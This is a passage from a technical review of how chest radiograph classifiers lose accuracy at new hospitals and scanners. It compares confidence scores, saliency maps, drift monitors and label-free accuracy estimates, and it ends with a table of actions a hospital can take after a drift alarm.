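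The figures for missed findings are more worrying. On CheXpert images, the DenseNet missed a finding in 11.3% of its negative calls, more than three times the rate at NIH, and its confidence score was worse at identifying those misses than it was at NIH. Higher prevalence would raise the miss rate even if the classifier worked equally well, but it wouldn't by itself make misses harder to distinguish from correct negative calls. The transformer's AUROC of 0.585 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

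We can use these AUROCs and the earlier bell-curve assumption to estimate how many misses a review would catch. Suppose that radiologists recheck the least confident negative calls and set the cutoff so that they recheck 20% of the correct negatives. They would catch about 69% of the DenseNet's misses at NIH but only about 45% at CheXpert, and about 30% of the transformer's misses at CheXpert.

The missed edema cases probably explain some of this fall. Many of their logits seem to have dropped far below the threshold, so they score as confident negatives.

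### Heat maps as an error signal

Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether saliency maps, such as Grad-CAM heat maps, could improve on confidence. They measured how strongly a map is concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the highlighting that falls there by the share of the image that the chest covers, so a map spread evenly over the image would score 1. They then fitted two logistic regressions on NIH images. One used confidence and the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, and the other also used the heat-map measure.

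For positive calls, adding the heat-map measure changed the error-detection AUROC by between −0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site.

In Hanoi, each added signal made the DenseNet's detector worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.685 with confidence alone to 0.669 when the mirror-image difference was added, and to 0.646 when the heat-map measure was added as well. Among NIH calls with similar confidence and mirror-image difference, heat maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common for wrong calls than for right ones, so the regression gave the heat-map measure a negative weight. In Hanoi, such maps were more common for right calls, so the negative weight pushed the score in the wrong direction. Refitting the regression with local labels corrected the sign but gave no clear improvement for positive calls.

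There is a mathematical reason to expect little from these maps. In the DenseNet, the value of a finding's full map, summed over the 10 × 10 grid, is

sum of the map = 100 × (z − b)

where z is the finding's logit and b its constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence behind the logit lies in the image. A confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest. The transformer has no such formula, but two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, gave it no useful signal for positive calls either.

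The study didn't test Mahalanobis distance or any other detector of unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show that confidence works better than those detectors. But combining a distance with confidence would carry the same risk, because a weight fitted at one hospital would suit the next only if unfamiliarity and error were related in the same way there. *ShiftGuard* tests whether a feature distance adds anything to confidence and entropy, but only on images from the training distribution, so its experiments can't show whether that relationship holds at another hospital.

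### AT-CXR: combining distance and confidence

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AT-CXR*, describe a system that uses both signals to decide which radiographs need a human reader. It looks for only one finding, edema. Its distance score doesn't come from the classifier's feature vector but from radiomics, a set of predefined measurements of brightness and texture over the whole image. The version with fixed rules works as follows:

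1. Compute the image's Mahalanobis distance from a reference set and the classifier's probability of edema.
2. Accept the prediction if the distance is within the range of 95% of reference images and the probability is at least 0.60.
3. Otherwise, run the classifier on slightly altered copies of the image. Accept the prediction if the probabilities hardly vary and average at least 0.60.
4. Otherwise, let four networks vote, and accept the majority's answer if at least three agree.
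5. Otherwise, have a vision-language model suggest a label and send the case to a human.

In another version, a language model chooses which of these checks to run. Taken literally, the 0.60 rule would never accept a clear negative at steps 2 or 3, because a low probability of edema counts as low confidence. Li and colleagues may mean confidence to be the probability of whichever answer the classifier gives.

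The test set was 1,000 NIH images, half of them with edema. The fixed-rule version was right on 93.8% and the other version on 95.3%, compared with 86.2% to 87.8% for single networks. These figures include the suggested labels for cases sent to a human. AURC was about 1%, compared with 4% to 5% for the single networks.

These results don't measure how the system would perform at a new hospital, because all the images came from NIH. The distance threshold should flag only about 5% of images like those in the reference set, so most of the improvement probably comes from the later checks. Li and colleagues give no results for the system without the distance score, so the score's contribution is unknown even at NIH.

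The even split between cases and non-cases also makes the results look better than they would in routine use. In the balanced test, 96.7% of the second version's positive calls were right. Edema is present in only 2.2% of the NIH test images that Chapagai and colleagues used. At that rate, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, only about 40% of the positive calls would be right.

The system's response to an unfamiliar image is the bigger concern for site shift. It can still automatically accept an image with a high distance if predictions on altered copies are stable or the four networks agree. Under the fixed rules, an image reaches a human only if the networks split two against two. Networks that learned from the same hospital can easily make the same mistake. A committee of networks like Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet and transformer would probably have agreed on the wrong predictions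 for the missed edema cases in CheXpert.

Sending every image with a high distance to a radiologist would be safer at a new site, but it could overwhelm the radiologists, because brightness and texture are likely to change with the scanner. Zamzmi and colleagues' detector, with limits set at NIH, flagged 85% of PadChest images. At a hospital with a similar rate, this rule would leave only about 15% of images to the classifier.

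### Using confidence as the main signal

There is a good case for starting with confidence, which needs no extra computation or example outliers. More complicated scores haven't consistently beaten it, with or without a shift. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, it was the best single score for positive calls in five of the six combinations of network and site, and only slightly behind the mirror-image difference in the sixth. Low confidence went with more errors at every site, for both positive and negative calls, whereas the heat maps' relation to correctness sometimes reversed.

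That is enough to decide which predictions a radiologist should check first. Exempting the confident predictions from review is much riskier, because the cutoff that makes this safe at one hospital may not do so at another. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports such a test on photographs of the retina. The researchers set a confidence cutoff to reach 95% accuracy on the accepted images, then applied it unchanged to two outside collections:

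| Test images | Share accepted | Accuracy among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images | 88% | 94.7% |
| JSIEC | 67% | 85.0% |
| RFMiD | 59% | 66.5% |

The network's confidence fell on the outside collections, and the share of images sent for review rose from 12% to 33% and 41%. But this wasn't nearly enough to keep the promised accuracy, and on RFMiD a third of the accepted predictions were wrong. The outside collections could include diseases that the network had no output for, so differences in scanners and clinics may account for only part of the drop. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* also finds that selective classification fails under shift in detecting diabetic retinopathy, even with Bayesian networks, which are designed to represent uncertainty about their weights.

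A stricter cutoff would send more cases to radiologists, but it can't be relied on to catch errors to which the classifier assigns high confidence because of the shift. For the edema cases at Stanford, it would have sent the negative predictions closest to the operating threshold first and the missed cases furthest below it last. Resetting the operating threshold would probably help more with those cases. Distance scores are still useful for catching misfiled images, such as knee radiographs.

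## Whether a warning comes before accuracy falls

If a classifier is less accurate at a new hospital than at the old one, it is less accurate from the first image. A detector can therefore warn only after accuracy has fallen, though it may do so before the hospital has the labels to measure the loss. The value of the warning depends on how long the hospital would otherwise wait for those labels and on whether the warning is related to accuracy. A detector that responds to every new scanner, harmful or not, would always warn early, but its warnings would rarely help the hospital judge whether accuracy had fallen.

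Harm here means measurably worse performance on a stated metric, such as a lower AUROC, not injury to a patient. An alarm warns about a batch of images, while a flag concerns a single image.

### When scanners change one at a time

An alarm can give true lead time when the change is gradual. Suppose a hospital has ten X-ray machines, each taking a tenth of the images, and replaces one a month. The classifier detects 80% of effusions on images from the old machines and 60% on images from the new ones. Overall sensitivity falls by 2 percentage points a month and reaches 70% after five months. If 70% is the lowest value the hospital will accept, an alarm in the second or third month leaves time to act.

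Whether the alarm comes that early depends on the size of the batch. Take the idealised detector from earlier, with 1,024 independent features, and suppose the new machines raise one of them by 3 standard deviations. If a share s of the images comes from new machines, the average of that feature rises by only 3s. In a batch of 200, the squared distance of the averaged features then rises by

200 × (3s)² = 1,800 s²

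against an ordinary spread of 45. The rise is 18 after one machine, 72 after two and 162 after three, so the alarm would probably come in the second or third month. A batch of 2,000 images takes ten days to collect at 200 a day, but the rise after one machine is already 180, which is enough for an alarm in the first month.

This lead time exists only for the hospital-wide average. For patients imaged on the first new machine, sensitivity is 60% from the day the hospital installs it, but the average obscures this because it includes the nine old machines. The hospital could track each machine separately without a detector because the image header normally names the equipment. Anthony and colleagues similarly distinguish a new device or site from artefacts that metadata can't identify, which therefore require a detector that works from the image. For scanners, a detector is most useful for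 changes that the header may not record, such as an update to the software that sets the contrast.

### How long labels take to reveal a loss

Suppose the hospital labels 1,000 radiographs, of which 50 show the finding, and measures an AUROC of 0.80. A standard approximation for the standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ n₀)

where A is the AUROC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative images, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 50 positive and 950 negative images, the standard error is 0.038. The table shows how it changes with the sample.

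| Labelled radiographs | Positive | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.019 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.015 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The number of positive images matters most, so a loss on a rare finding takes much longer to confirm than a loss on a common one. The AUROC of Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet fell by 0.033 on average between NIH and CheXpert, which is less than one standard error in the first row. The hospital would need about 8,200 labelled radiographs, or six weeks of images at 200 a day, to have an 80% chance of confirming a loss of that size for a finding with 5% prevalence. This assumes that the AUROC at the training hospital is known exactly, so the true requirement is slightly higher.

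A failed threshold can be detected much faster. The same DenseNet missed nearly all the edema cases in CheXpert. If its sensitivity had stayed at the NIH value of 42.4%, the chance of missing ten edema cases in a row would be 0.4%, so ten labelled cases would have been enough to cast serious doubt on the threshold. At the NIH prevalence of 2.2%, finding ten cases takes about 450 radiographs, or two to three days of work. A hospital could shorten the search by looking for edema in radiologists' reports.

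Reports are the quickest source of labels where a radiologist still reads every image, but they can mislead. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) points out that clinical context shapes a report, while experts who label images usually work without the patient's history. If the developer used one kind of label and the new hospital uses the other, the hospital would need some images labelled both ways before comparing its score with the developer's.

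### Detectable changes and harmful changes

Badea and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether an alarm means that accuracy has fallen. They used the two earlier DenseNets, trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and the same 30 artificial conditions for NIH images, which consist of ten kinds of alteration at three strengths each. For each condition, they compared 200 altered images with 200 unaltered reference images.

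One monitor used the feature vector, condensed to 64 numbers, and another used the logits for five findings. Both computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of those numbers between the two batches. To check whether the MMD was larger than chance would produce, the test pooled the 400 images, split them at random 999 times and recomputed the MMD each time. It raised an alarm if fewer than about 5% of the random splits gave an MMD at least as large as the original.

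Across both classifiers, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. For the mildest alterations, the rates were 90% and 45%. On unaltered images, each monitor gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests per classifier, about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate should produce. At that rate, a hospital testing daily would get a false alarm about every three weeks.

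The researchers then changed the feature vectors directly, in ways that cancel out in the last layer and so leave all 18 of the classifier's outputs intact. They tested three sizes of change on each of the two classifiers. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the logit monitor in none. The diagnoses couldn't have become worse, because no probability or positive call had changed. The changes were realistic in size for this experiment, since their MMD values fell within the range for the altered images.

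The opposite failure also occurred in a follow-up with two newer networks, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS. Badea and colleagues shifted the features just enough to raise all five logits by 0.5 or 1. This worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0). The logit monitor raised an alarm in all four cases and the feature monitor in none. With the original DenseNets, similar shifts set off the feature monitor in five of six cases and the logit monitor in three, so which monitor is more sensitive depends on the network.

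An alarm only gives a yes or no, but the size of the underlying signal might predict how much harm a change does. To test this, the team fitted a simple regression on nine kinds of alteration with one classifier, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind with the other classifier. They compared its error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average harm in the fitting data. Values below 1 in the table mean the regression did better than the baseline.

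| Signal | Brier score | AUROC loss | F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.459 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
| Shift in average logits | 0.705 | 0.931 | 1.094 |
| MMD of probabilities | 0.850 | 0.585 | 0.748 |
| MMD of logits | 0.884 | 0.586 | 0.768 |
| Shift in average features | 1.038 | 0.603 | 0.679 |
| MMD of features | 1.112 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

Output-based signals predicted the change in Brier score best. Three of them, all except the MMD of logits, did significantly better than both the average-harm baseline and a second baseline that used only the alteration's strength. The shift in average probabilities has a built-in advantage here because the Brier score is computed from the probabilities.

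For AUROC loss, the MMD of features ranked first and the shift in average probabilities ranked last. The last place makes sense because probabilities can all fall together without changing the order of the images. But the MMD of probabilities scored 0.585, nearly the same as the 0.570 for features. The AUROC results therefore suggest that the problem is more that the average shift summarizes the outputs poorly than that the outputs lack the necessary information. The AUROC and F1 comparisons were exploratory and did not include significance tests.

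Some detectable changes helped, with average calibration error improving in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and condition. If a third of the shifts at a hospital caused harm, and a monitor raised an alarm for 97% of harmful shifts and 97% of harmless ones, the probability of harm after an alarm would still be one third. The hospital would learn that something had changed, but nothing about whether the change was harmful.

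These results have substantial limits. The alterations are synthetic, and real scanners differ in more ways than brightness or blur. The two classifiers had average AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on the NIH images. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.75 in advance but kept both classifiers after seeing the scores. A weak classifier has less accuracy to lose, which could change how the signals rank. The two newer networks, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.772, reproduced the six-to-none result, so that result doesn't seem to depend on weak classifiers.

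The reference images came from NIH, not from the hospitals that supplied the classifiers' training images. The study therefore tests monitoring after a classifier has moved to a new hospital, and does not test whether monitoring would detect the move. It also does not measure the time between an alarm and a loss of accuracy, because each condition is a single comparison of two batches.

### An alarm during the pandemic

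Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a natural example in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 frontal chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. COVID-19 changed these images because hazy opacities in both lungs became common and fewer patients came in with other conditions.

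The team compared batches of 500 images from different months, with a 30-day gap between them. Their detector combined the outputs of a 14-finding classifier with features from an autoencoder. It detected the start and end of the first wave, both after a delay. The average AUROC across findings stayed about the same throughout.

Here the alarm came without a fall in aggregate performance, but that doesn't prove the classifier handled the new patients well. COVID-19 was not one of its fourteen findings, so failing to recognise the disease would not directly lower the score. The CheXpert labeller extracted the labels from reports, and it may have made different mistakes during the pandemic. An average over fourteen findings can also hide a loss on one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of images from one of the system's hospitals, aggregate scores changed by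 less than 3%, but the F1 scores of individual findings changed more.

In the same study, the test never reached significance with batches of 500 images, even when the researchers replaced half of each batch with images from male patients. With 4,000 images, it reached significance once they had replaced 40% of the batch. At 200 radiographs a day, collecting 4,000 takes 20 days. The labelled edema cases in the earlier example would have revealed the failed threshold more than two weeks before then. Scanner changes are often easier to detect than a change in the patients' sex, so an alarm for those could come sooner.

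Kore and colleagues also give a reason to monitor images even when labels are available. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of images from the old scanner and 30% from the new one, and that each month the hospital labels 90 images from the old scanner and 10 from the new. The measured error rate is 12%. If the new scanner later takes 90% of all images, the true error rate rises to 28%, but the hospital will still measure 12% if it keeps the same sampling plan. An alarm from image monitoring would be a reason to redraw the sample to match the new mix of scanners.

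A drift warning can also come at the same time as the fall in accuracy rather than before it. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a classifier that checks the position of feeding tubes on radiographs. A sudden switch to another manufacturer's equipment triggered a clear drift warning (P < .001, compared with P = .41 without drift), but the AUROC fell at the same time. The AUROC fell in all the tests with new equipment, patient ages or departments, so this study can't show whether a harmless change would also trigger the warning.

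### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm doesn't measure how much a shift harms accuracy, so some researchers try to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled data. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) argue that drift detection doesn't adequately measure how a shift affects performance, and they propose an estimator for tabular data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) argues that shift-based monitors raise false alarms when a shift is harmless, and instead tracks disagreement between models. Like ensembles, this method may miss mistakes that the models share.

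*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test on chest radiographs. The simplest method in the paper assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a classifier makes 100 positive calls with an average probability of 0.70, and 900 negative calls with an average probability of 0.05. The method estimates that 70 of the positive calls are right and 45 of the negative calls are misses, for a sensitivity of 70/115, or 61%.

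Two other methods use labelled images from the training hospital to relate confidence to accuracy. Average threshold confidence (ATC) sets a confidence cutoff so that the share of these images above it equals the known accuracy. The share of the new hospital's images above the same cutoff is then the estimate of accuracy there. Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the drop in average confidence from the known accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues extended both methods by treating positive and negative calls separately, which gives estimates of true and false positives and true and false negatives.

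Classifiers for effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax were trained separately on CheXpert Plus, PadChest and NIH, and each was tested on all three collections. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates, first on images from the training collection and then on images from the other two.

| Method | AUROC, home / away | Sensitivity, home / away | Precision, home / away |
|---|---|---|---|
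| Probabilities at face value | 0.024 / 0.079 | 0.127 / 0.124 | 0.471 / 0.476 |
| ATC | 0.005 / 0.052 | 0.025 / 0.160 | 0.008 / 0.236 |
| ATC, positive and negative calls separate | 0.005 / 0.074 | 0.040 / 0.105 | 0.009 / 0.148 |
| DoC | 0.004 / 0.064 | 0.024 / 0.146 | 0.008 / 0.192 |
| DoC, positive and negative calls separate | 0.006 / 0.122 | 0.024 / 0.188 | 0.008 / 0.155 |

All the methods except the first are very accurate at the home hospital, where they are least needed. At other hospitals, the best label-free estimate of AUROC is off by 0.052 on average. An estimate from the 1,000 labelled radiographs in the earlier example would be off by about 0.030, and about 340 of those radiographs, including 17 positive cases, would be enough to match the label-free estimate's accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues describe their estimates as reliable under real shifts, which seems generous because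 the best estimate of sensitivity is off by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Their two controlled experiments show where the estimates go wrong. In one, they added white bars to most of the effusion images in training so that the classifier would use the bars as a shortcut. When they then changed which images had bars, accuracy fell, and the estimators detected the fall but underestimated it. In the other, they varied the prevalence of effusion from 5% to 95%, and none of the methods estimated accuracy well. The prevalence correction explains the first method's errors. If outputs are calibrated at a prevalence of 38%, an output of 0.50 corresponds to a true probability of only 8% when the prevalence is 5%, but the method still counts it as 50%.

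Confidence-based estimates would probably also have missed much of the edema failure. Suppose a new scanner lowers every logit in the face-value example, leaving 15 positive calls with an average probability of 0.65 and 985 negative calls with an average of 0.02. The estimated sensitivity is about 33%. But 115 patients still have the finding, and the 15 positive calls can include at most 15 of them, so the true sensitivity is no more than 13%. The estimate is too high because the lower probabilities also reduce the estimated prevalence of the disease.

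*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that many of these methods assume the relation between image and label stays the same when the images change. Under that assumption, a developer can compute accuracy on labelled reference images, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. A change in labelling rules breaks the assumption, and a new scanner can break it too if the same grey level now means something different for the diagnosis.

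Better calibration may help. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately and combine several confidence scores, because a single correction suits common classes better than rare ones. They report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. But Flühmann and colleagues had tried class-specific temperatures with the face-value method on chest radiographs and found no systematic improvement, even though calibration improved. The use of several scores and the choice of tasks could each explain some of the difference.

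Another approach, from *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), trains a second model to estimate each prediction's error, then chooses a cutoff so that at most 20% of the cases it selects are false alarms. A rise in the share of selected cases suggests harm. This worked even with quite poor error models, which explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. At new sites, the share of false alarms usually stayed below 25%. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on radiographs and found that it predicted harm no better than the average-harm baseline, but they don't consider this a fair test of the original method. Their error models explained only 6% to 8% of the variation.

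Warning of a fall in accuracy before a new scanner images its first patient requires simulating that scanner's images. Stammel and colleagues do this by converting images with a generative model, which needs images from the target scanner but no diagnoses for them. A manufacturer could collect such images at one hospital before selling the scanner to others. The converted images predicted the change in performance better than ordinary image edits only for the move to Philips. For the move to IDC, they did no better than blurring the images, with an average error of 0.032 compared with 0.031 for blurring. On mammograms, the method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for 96% of combinations of classifier and scanner, but it tended to underestimate the losses.

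### Should a classifier tolerate a new scanner or a detector reject it?

Anthony and colleagues argue for detecting unfamiliar images and filtering out unreliable predictions on them, because networks often lose accuracy on such images and nobody can list in advance every kind that a hospital will encounter. They also cite American and European regulatory guidance on the need for machine-learning systems to handle out-of-distribution inputs. At Stanford, for example, a detector that rejected images with unfamiliar contrast would have sent the missed edema cases to a radiologist on the first day, even if nobody knew that the threshold had failed.

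The argument for tolerating shift is that an effusion is the same disease on any scanner, and a classifier that rejects images from a new scanner is of no use there. Zamzmi and colleagues' detector, with its NIH limits, would have rejected most of PadChest. The rejected images may include some that the classifier reads particularly well. In PadChest, for example, classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* cites methods that effectively reduce the losses from acquisition shift by adjusting the images or correcting the classifier's outputs. If such a correction works, rejecting the images discards usable predictions.

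Training a classifier to ignore scanner differences should remove scanner information from its feature vector, which would make a distance score computed from that vector less able to detect a new scanner. Using a separate network for detection avoids this problem. In the batch tests of *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, a network trained without labels on ordinary photographs was especially good at detecting changes in PadChest's mix of scanners. A hospital may therefore not need radiographs to train a detection network.

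The effect of rejecting the classifier's output depends on what the classifier is for. If a radiologist reads every image anyway, rejection only removes the classifier's help. If the classifier decides whose images a radiologist reads first, or replaces a second reader, rejection creates extra work or delay. In either case, the better default seems to be to reject images from an unfamiliar scanner until the hospital has tested the classifier on a labelled sample from it, and to accept them afterwards if the results are good. A permanent rule against unfamiliar scanners would keep rejecting images even after the hospital had evidence that the classifier was accurate on them.

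### What to do after an alarm

The hospital can respond to an alarm in several ways, most of which require some labels. For each combination of results from the detector and a labelled sample, the table gives the action they justify.

| Detector | Labelled sample | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Not yet available | A new scanner or file conversion | Inspect the pipeline and label a local sample |
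| Alarm | No harm | First COVID-19 wave in Mississauga, by average AUROC | Keep the model, look for losses on single findings and update the sampling plan |
| Alarm | Harm, ranking intact | A scanner that lowers every logit equally | Reset the thresholds |
| Alarm | Harm, ranking worse | Feeding-tube classifier on another manufacturer's images | Withdraw the model until retraining or correction restores its accuracy |
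| Silence | No harm | Ordinary operation | Continue routine labelled checks |
| Silence | Harm | Raised logits that the feature monitor missed | Check the labels, then reset the thresholds or withdraw the model |

Inspecting the pipeline comes first because it is quick and can reveal faults that shouldn't be fixed by retraining. Inverted greys, like those in the Fujifilm images at Mount Sinai, are visible at a glance, and the image headers may show a new machine or a different mix of views. Badea and colleagues recommend this inspection when the features change but the outputs don't. They would withdraw or recalibrate a model only with further evidence, such as delayed labels or a change in the outputs, or under a rule set in advance.

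The outputs that a monitor tracks also need checking. In the classifiers that Badea and colleagues used, seven of the 18 outputs, including those for nodules, masses and fibrosis, were constant because their weights were so close to zero. A monitor that tracked one of these outputs would give no warning, however much the images changed.

Resetting thresholds without labels is risky because a change in scanner can look like a change in prevalence. Suppose a new scanner lowers every logit by 1, so an image that should get a probability of 50% gets 27%. If the hospital mistakes this for a fall in prevalence and lowers the logits by another 1, the image gets 12%, which makes the error worse. With batches of 500 images, the method in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time and acquisition shifts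 89% of the time, averaged over several kinds of medical image. When both occurred together in PadChest, it was right 77% of the time with 1,000 images.

A diagnosis of the shift that is wrong in one case out of four, or even one in ten, can help decide what to investigate but is too unreliable for automatic correction. A few hundred local labels are enough to check whether sensitivity has collapsed, but detecting a small loss in AUROC takes thousands. A hospital that needs to rule out a small loss therefore has to keep collecting labels whether or not there has been an alarm.
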